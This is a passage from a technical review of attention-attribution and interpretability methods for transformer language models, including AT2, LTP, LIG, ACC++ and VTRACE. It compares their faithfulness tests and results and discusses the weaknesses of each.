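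The comparison favors AT2 in two ways. AT2 learned from random removals and the tests also use removals, while the gradient method had no such training. The gradient method was also weak, since it used only the size of the plain gradient for each token. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test IG, attention times gradient, AttAttr or LAtAttr.

AT2 also helped models answer questions from HotpotQA, which provides several passages for each question, most of them irrelevant. On 4,000 questions, the models' answers improved when they were given only the passages that AT2 scored highest. The improvement was larger than when passages were selected using average attention or 32 removals per text.

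### Problems with removing tokens

Most recent tests remove tokens and measure how the output changes. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, object that this gives generative models inputs unlike any they saw in training. Their test instead uses automatically generated alternatives that read as normal text, which makes it the closest successor to the 2021 experiment.

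Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a different problem with tests that keep each token with a probability equal to its score. In these tests, a method with higher scores overall keeps more of the text. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept about 80 tokens and IG kept about 18. The random scores got the better result (0.132 against 0.089), even though they contain no information about the model.

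Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected number of tokens. They repeat the test for many values of that number and average the results. One measure is higher when the tokens a method keeps preserve the output, and the other is higher when removing the tokens it scores as important changes the output. The table gives averages over five datasets for selected methods, and higher is better. Grad-ELLM, their own method, combines gradients with attention.

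| Method | Keeping, Llama-3.1-8B | Removing, Llama-3.1-8B | Keeping, Llama-3.1-70B | Removing, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.510 | 0.377 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| IG | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.593 | 0.420 |

No method was best throughout. On the larger model, plain attention did better than IG on both measures, and IG did slightly worse than random scores when tokens were removed. Huang and Chan also report that most methods beat random scores only when the share of tokens was set above one half.

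Grad-ELLM's lead on the smaller model depends on one dataset. The removal scores for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, are between 1.6 and 2.4, while all the others are below 1, so BoolQ dominates the average. Without it, Grad-ELLM would average 0.55 and last-layer attention 0.57. Huang and Chan also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses separately for each dataset and model, based on the same measures. This gives it an advantage similar to the one from the thresholds in the 2021 experiment.

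They repeated the tests with all attention weights fixed at their values from the original text. Link scores involve the same choice, since later layers can either keep their attention or recompute it. On Llama-3.1-8B, Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh of nine methods on the removal measure, and a method that sets value vectors to zero rose from eighth to first. The results of a future comparison of LAtAttr with joint scaling could easily depend on this choice, so the comparison should report both versions of the test.

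### A comparison on Llama-3.1-8B

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) provides another broad comparison. Its method, LTP, starts from the direction in the final vector that raises the predicted token's score and carries it backward through the model. At each attention step, half of the signal goes through the values and half through the queries and keys. Multiplying the result by a token's embedding gives that token's score. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass.

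They replaced token embeddings with zeros in order of importance and measured the probability of the correct next token. In one test they removed the most important tokens, and in the other they kept only those tokens. The table gives the area under the probability curve from the second test minus the area under the curve from the first, so higher is better. The tasks are completing factual statements (Known 1000), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and judging film reviews (IMDb).

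| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Mean attention from the last token | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Input times gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| IG | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

LTP did best on all three tasks, but on SQuAD it was only slightly better than mean attention. Mean attention also beat token IG on every task, so a new link-scoring method should have to beat both. These results don't contradict the early criticism of attention, because mean attention failed badly on another model, Phi-3.5-mini.

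Attention rollout did much worse than the plain average, and worse than random scores on Known 1000. Its known bias toward early tokens in generative models may be one reason. Other ways of chaining scores can work better. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) builds graphs from the scores of five existing methods and reports better faithfulness in all 40 comparisons. The comparisons cover two models, two datasets and two closely related measures, so the results are not independent.

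Jantsch and colleagues also varied how LTP splits the signal between the paths that carry content and those that control attention and the MLP blocks. On Known 1000, token scores were most accurate when 50 to 70 percent of the signal went through the content paths. Ignoring the control paths made the scores worse, which gives some indirect support to LAtAttr's practice of counting a link's effect on later attention. However, the earlier LRP results on short film reviews suggested the opposite, and neither experiment scored links.

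This comparison also omits AttAttr and LAtAttr. Testing LAtAttr on Llama-3.1-8B would be feasible, since the 50 yes/no questions would take about 32,000 forward and backward passes with 20 steps. An informative test would use several hundred questions, set the threshold on separate examples, and include AT2 and mean attention among the baselines.

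## What attention links leave out

A link score takes the attention weight as given and estimates how that weight affected the prediction, so it does not explain why the weight was large. It also covers only one of the routes by which the tokens entering a layer shape the vectors leaving it. The residual connection carries each position's own vector past the attention step, which no link score counts, and the vector at position j also affects position i's attention through its key.

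### Following a vector through the whole layer

In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the weighted value vector, a first step beyond using the attention weight alone. With this measure, they found that BERT reduces the influence of common words through their value vectors. The length of a word's transformed value vector had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the word's rarity, compared with 0.06 for the attention weight.

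Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, added the residual connection and layer normalization to the analysis. Layer normalization rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. They split the result at each position into a part from the position's own token and a part from all other tokens, then compared their lengths. The table gives the average share from other tokens.

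| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, with the residual connection assumed to carry half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weights, value vectors and the actual residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| All of these and normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

An attention map therefore greatly exaggerates how much one layer mixes the tokens. Attention rollout assumes the half-and-half split in the third row, which also appears to be far too much mixing.

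These numbers seem to conflict with Brunner and colleagues' finding that a token's own contribution was only about 31 percent after BERT's first layer. Part of the difference comes from how the two studies add up the other tokens' contributions. Brunner and colleagues added the lengths of separate gradients, while Kobayashi and colleagues added the vectors and then measured the sum's length. The lengths of a hundred vectors of length 1 that point in unrelated directions total 100, but the sum of those vectors has a length of only about 10. Neither figure is simply the share of information that came from a token.

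The MLP block is harder to include because it is nonlinear, so its output does not split neatly into one part per token. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, used IG for this step. Suppose a unit in the block receives parts x₁, …, x_n from the n tokens, with sum s, and outputs g(s), where g(0) = 0. On a straight path from zero, the IG score of token j is

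$$x_j\int_0^1 g'(\alpha s)\,d\alpha = x_j\,\frac{g(s)}{s}$$

Each token's share of the unit's output equals its share of the summed input. For example, if the function replaces negative numbers with zero and the unit receives 3 from one token and −1 from another, the output is 2 and the scores are 3 and −1. If the second token instead sends −4, the sum is −1, so the output and both scores are 0.

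One study ranked all token pairs by contribution before and after the MLP and measured the change as 1 minus the rank correlation. The change averaged 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. The MLP often strengthened contributions between pieces of the same word or between words in a fixed expression. The residual connection and normalization then cancelled much of the change, partly because the vector on the residual connection was more than twice as long as the MLP's output in most layers. For maps of token contributions, leaving out the residual connection seems to be a bigger mistake than leaving out the MLP.

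### LIG: integrated gradients from one layer to the next

*LIG*, from June 2026, applies IG to a layer as a whole. The inputs are the token vectors that enter the layer, and the outputs are the vectors that leave it. (CA-LIG, despite its similar name, applies IG to the score of a class.)

IG needs an output that is a single number, but a layer produces a vector at each position. LIG uses the distance that this vector has moved from its starting point. Let x_j be the vector that enters at position j, x⁰_j its reference value, and y_i(α) the vector that leaves at position i when the inputs are a fraction α of the way along the path. The score of input token j for output token i is

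$$S_{ij} = (x_j - x_j^0)\cdot\int_0^1\frac{\partial D_i(\alpha)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha, \qquad D_i(\alpha) = \lVert y_i(\alpha) - y_i(0)\rVert$$

By completeness, the scores for output token i add up to the full distance D_i(1). Dividing each score by this distance gives shares that sum to 1, though some can be negative.

AttAttr scales attention weights, while LIG scales the token vectors and recomputes the layer's queries, keys and softmax at every step. Every attention map on LIG's path is therefore valid, and a token gets credit for attracting attention as well as for the content it passes on.

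The distance weights all directions equally, even though the rest of the model doesn't. Suppose one token adds (3, 0) to an output vector and a second adds (0, 0.4). If the layer is linear, the first token gets 98 percent of the credit. But if later layers use only the second coordinate, the second token is responsible for the entire effect on the prediction.

LIG can also divide a layer into two stages. The first goes from the token vectors to the output of each head, and the second goes from the heads' outputs to the vector that leaves the layer. The second stage includes the MLP, so the paper names it after the MLP, but it also includes the residual connection and normalization. If P_ijh is token j's share of head h's output at position i, and Q_ih is that head's share of the final vector at i, the combined share is

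$$\hat S_{ij} = \sum_h P_{ijh}\,Q_{ih}$$

In a layer with two heads, for example, a token might provide 70 percent of the first head's output and 20 percent of the second's. If the heads contribute 60 and 40 percent of the final vector, the token's combined share is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.5.

### Do the two stages match the whole layer?

The main experiment compared the combined shares with those from applying IG to the whole layer at once. It ran BERT-base on 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank (a standard collection of parsed English text), typically with 32 steps per path. The mismatch is the distance between an output token's two lists of shares, averaged over sentences, layers and tokens.

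One reference point was a zero vector for every token. The other gave every input token the output token's vector, so that the path starts from identical tokens. This second choice makes the output token's score for itself zero, so some versions of *LIG* estimate that self-score from the results with a zero reference.

| Reference for the whole layer | Lowest mismatch |
|---|---|
| Output token | 0.214 |
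| Zero | 0.769 |
| Output token, with an estimated self-score | 0.784 |

The paper warns against comparing these rows because changing the reference for the whole layer changes both the target and its scale. The first row therefore does not show that the output token is the better reference.

The residual connection probably explains most of the gap. In the second stage, LIG holds the residual vector at its actual value, so the combined shares give the output token no credit for it. When the whole layer starts from zero, the residual vector grows along the path and the output token gets that credit. If the residual connection carries most of the vector, as the 2021 study found, the two lists will differ greatly in the score of a single token. With the output token as the reference, the residual vector stays constant in both calculations and both self-scores are zero. The two lists therefore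 agree best when they leave out what may well be the largest contribution in the layer. *LIG* does not offer this explanation. One could test it by adding the residual vector as an input to the second stage.

Within each row, the reference for the MLP stage hardly mattered. Whether the heads' outputs started from zero or from their values at the beginning of the attention path changed the mismatch by at most about 0.001. The reference for the attention stage mattered more. In the first row, adding the estimated self-score to that stage raised the mismatch from 0.214 to 0.239.

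A low mismatch shows that two ways of applying IG agree, but both could still be wrong about the model. The experiment did not include deleting tokens or comparing LIG with the norm-based maps. *LIG* presents the separation of attention and MLP contributions as an advance over the 2020 norm-based analysis, but the 2023 version of that analysis already covered the MLP.

LIG also measures effects on the next layer, and a token can shape the next layer's vectors without affecting the prediction. In the last layer of a BERT classifier, for example, LIG scores contributions at every position, while link scores are zero everywhere except at the classification token.

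The scores take a lot of computation because each output token needs its own gradients. For a 25-token sentence, the attention stage alone takes 25 × 12 × 12 × 32 = 115,200 gradient calculations over all layers and heads, though each runs through only one head. The paper gives the amount of computation as the reason for testing only BERT-base.

### Why was the weight large?

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses IG to explain a single attention weight. Its method, ACC++, finds the earlier parts of the model that caused a head to attend where it did.

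Because of the residual connections, the vector at each position is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP blocks. The match score is the product of the query-side vector, the head's fixed matrix and the key-side vector, so multiplying out the sum shows how much each component added to the score. ACC++ also uses singular value decomposition to split the matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query side and one for the key side. Each candidate cause is one component's output along one of these directions.

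A large contribution to the match score is not enough to cause a large attention weight, since the softmax makes positions compete. Let C_mk be the amount that candidate m adds to the match score between positions i and k, after division by the square root of d. ACC++ scales all the match scores in row i from zero to their actual values. The path starts with equal attention on every available position, and p_k(t) is the weight on position k at point t. The credit of candidate m for the weight on position j is

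$$\mathrm{Credit}_m = \int_0^1 p_j(t)\Big(C_{mj} - \sum_k C_{mk}\,p_k(t)\Big)\,dt$$

The sum over k is the candidate's average contribution across the row, weighted by attention. A candidate gets credit only if it contributes more to position j than this average. The credits add up to the actual weight minus the weight under equal attention.

In the three-token example, the match scores after division were 2, 1 and 0, which gave "It" a weight of 0.665. Suppose three components produced these scores.

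| Component | Added for "It" | Added for "was" | Added for "cold" | Credit for the weight on "It" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

The first two components add the same amount to the match score for "It", but only the second increases the head's attention to it. The third reduces that attention. The total is 0.665 minus 1/3.

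ACC++ credits a component for its effect on the whole row, so a component that adds the same amount to every match score in the row, as the first one does, always gets zero credit. ACC++ therefore needs no convention for fixing the overall level of the match scores, unlike IG applied to each score separately.

ACC++ then removes candidates in order of credit until the attention weight falls below a threshold, set between 1.5 and 2.5 times the weight under equal attention. With 20 available positions and a factor of 2.5, for example, the threshold is 0.125. ACC++ recalculates the weight after each removal but not the credits, so the ranking can become outdated, as with the head-pruning methods that score heads only once.

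To trace a full circuit, the method starts from components that directly affect the answer and works backward, explaining each attention weight it encounters. This takes only one forward pass of the model. The 64 steps of the integral take little computation because they involve a single row of attention.

### What ACC++ found

The main task tests whether a model can tell who receives something. Each sentence names two people and stops just before the recipient's name. For example, if the two people are Mary and John, and John is handing over a bottle, the correct next word is "Mary". An earlier version of the method replaced the softmax with a linear approximation. The table compares the average number of connections in the earlier version's circuits with the average in ACC++'s.

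| Model | Earlier version | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |

The smaller circuits overlapped with reference circuits from other methods about as much as the old ones did. ACC++ also pairs components with directions more precisely than the earlier version, so the softmax calculation is not the only reason the circuits are smaller.

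Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each connection based on texts where it was strongly active. They then tested whether a language model judge accepted the description more often for such texts than for random ones. By this standard, 63 percent of connections were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50 percent in Pythia and 31 percent in Gemma. The test is fairly lenient, because a description can pass while missing much of what a connection does. The share was also lowest in the largest model, which is discouraging for using the method on even larger ones.

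The circuits varied with the prompt. In GPT-2 Small they fell into two groups according to the order of the names, while in Pythia they depended more on the wording. One GPT-2 head that copies the correct name to the answer appeared in both groups but used different cues in each. When the correct name came second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name came first, the head relied on more general signs of parallel structure. The link from the end of the sentence to the correct name could score high in both cases, so the score would not show which cues the head used.

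In the multilingual model mGPT, circuits for the same task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese shared many components but often used language-specific signals. Circuits differed more when the languages were less closely related, and the correlation between circuit difference and the languages' genetic distance was 0.88. That correlation is suggestive at best, because four languages give only six pairs.

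ACC++ can find that an MLP block wrote the signal that attracted attention, but it does not trace what caused the block to write that signal.

### VTRACE and indirect routes

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) addresses a practical version of the problem. Vision-language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so a detail in an image may reach the answer through many generated words. The paper's method, VTRACE, builds a matrix of contributions between all pairs of tokens without using gradients.

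For each layer, let Δ_i be the vector that the attention step adds at position i. Let f_j be what a head would contribute if it put all its attention on position j, and let f̃_j be f_j minus the average for input tokens of the same type (image or text). The entry for position i drawing on position j is

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell}\frac{\Big[\sum_h A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}\,\tilde f^{(\ell,h)}_j\cdot\Delta^{(\ell)}_i\Big]^+}{\lVert\Delta^{(\ell)}_i\rVert}$$

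where L is the number of layers and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. The entry measures how far j's contribution points in the same direction as the total update at i. This is closely related to link scores. Without the subtraction and the plus sign, each layer's term would be the IG score of the pair if one scaled the layer's attention from zero and took the length of the update as the output, instead of the prediction. Subtracting the average addresses a known weakness of such scores, which divide any component that the value vectors share in proportion to the attention weights.

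VTRACE then divides the matrix by its largest entry and adds up direct and indirect routes:

$$R = W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots = (I - W)^{-1} - I$$

The series ends because each position draws only on earlier ones. Unlike rollout, which multiplies the maps of successive layers, VTRACE averages over layers first, so it can count a route that uses layer 20 and then layer 5. Information can't travel through the layers in that order.

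VTRACE's final step corrects the balance between image and text. Three extra forward passes measure how much less likely the response becomes without the image, without the text, and without both. If the log-probability falls by 1, 2 and 4 respectively, the Shapley value assigns 1.5 to the image and 2.5 to the text. VTRACE rescales the image scores so that the image and text totals have this ratio. Only this step measures an effect on the output, and it treats the image and the text each as a single block.

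Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods, including rollout and AttnLRP, on six visual reasoning benchmarks using the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. They restored or removed input tokens in order of score and tracked the likelihood of the model's original response. With image and text tokens ranked together, VTRACE improved the average insertion result by 7.1 percent and the deletion result by 18 percent. The next table shows the results of leaving out parts of the method.

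| Version | Restoring tokens (higher is better) | Removing tokens (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| No subtraction of averages | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| No correction between image and text | 0.602 | 0.200 |
| No indirect routes | 0.470 | 0.273 |

Indirect routes account for most of the improvement. With the direct pair scores alone, the insertion result falls below that of plain attention rollout, which averages about 0.53 over the six benchmarks. The test evaluates rankings of single tokens, so it does not show whether individual entries in the matrix are correct.

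VTRACE takes 0.24 seconds to explain one part of a response and 0.26 seconds to explain every generated token. At about 3,000 tokens, it used 31 gigabytes of memory, compared with 87 for AttnLRP. Yuan and colleagues did not compare VTRACE with AttAttr or LAtAttr.

### Can one score answer both questions?

The methods give credit to different things for different effects.

| Method | What gets the credit | For what effect |
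|---|---|---|
| Norm-based maps | A token's vector | The vector it adds at another position in one layer |
| LIG | A token's vector | How far a layer's output moves from its reference |
| VTRACE | An earlier token | Updates at later tokens, directly or through others |
| ACC++ | An earlier component, in one direction | One attention weight |
| LAtAttr | One attention link | The prediction |

None of these methods explains both what causes an attention weight and how that weight affects the prediction. LAtAttr does this partly, because its score for a link includes the link's influence on attention in later layers, but it does not explain the link's own weight. Token methods that follow gradients or relevance through the softmax include both the causes and the effects of attention weights, but merge them into one number per token.

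Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, first break the model's vectors into features, which are directions that often have a recognizable meaning. They then make two separate but connected calculations. One divides a head's match score among pairs of features at the two positions being compared. The other measures how much each head contributes to a connection between features in a graph that leads to the answer.

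They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". An earlier graph showed only that the answer "Sally" came from the first "Sally". The new method showed that the responsible heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from the keys of these heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. Their method explains the match score before the softmax, but does not yet automatically identify the competition between positions, which ACC++ includes.

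One can't combine the answers to the two questions by multiplying them. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes that the features that matter for a head's output need not be those that determine its attention. The product can even have the wrong sign. In the earlier example, a head with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on tokens with values of 1 and 3 has an output of 1.2. Suppose a single component raised the first weight from 0.5 to 0.9. The component gets a credit of 0.4 for that weight, and the first link has a score of 0.9, so their product is positive. But equal weights would have given an output of 2, so the component lowered the output by 0.8.

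A joint score could follow the path that ACC++ uses while measuring the model's output F instead of the attention weight. For candidate m and row i, it would be

$$\mathrm{Joint}_m = \int_0^1\sum_k C_{mk}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_{ik}}\,dt$$

where s_ik is the match score after division by the square root of d, and the gradient is taken at each point on the path. In the example this gives −0.8, the correct effect. If one scaled all the match scores in a layer together and let later layers recompute their attention, the number of passes would be the same as for LAtAttr. The scores would then explain the change from equal attention to the model's actual attention, which is a different quantity from the effect of removing the links. None of these papers computes such a score.
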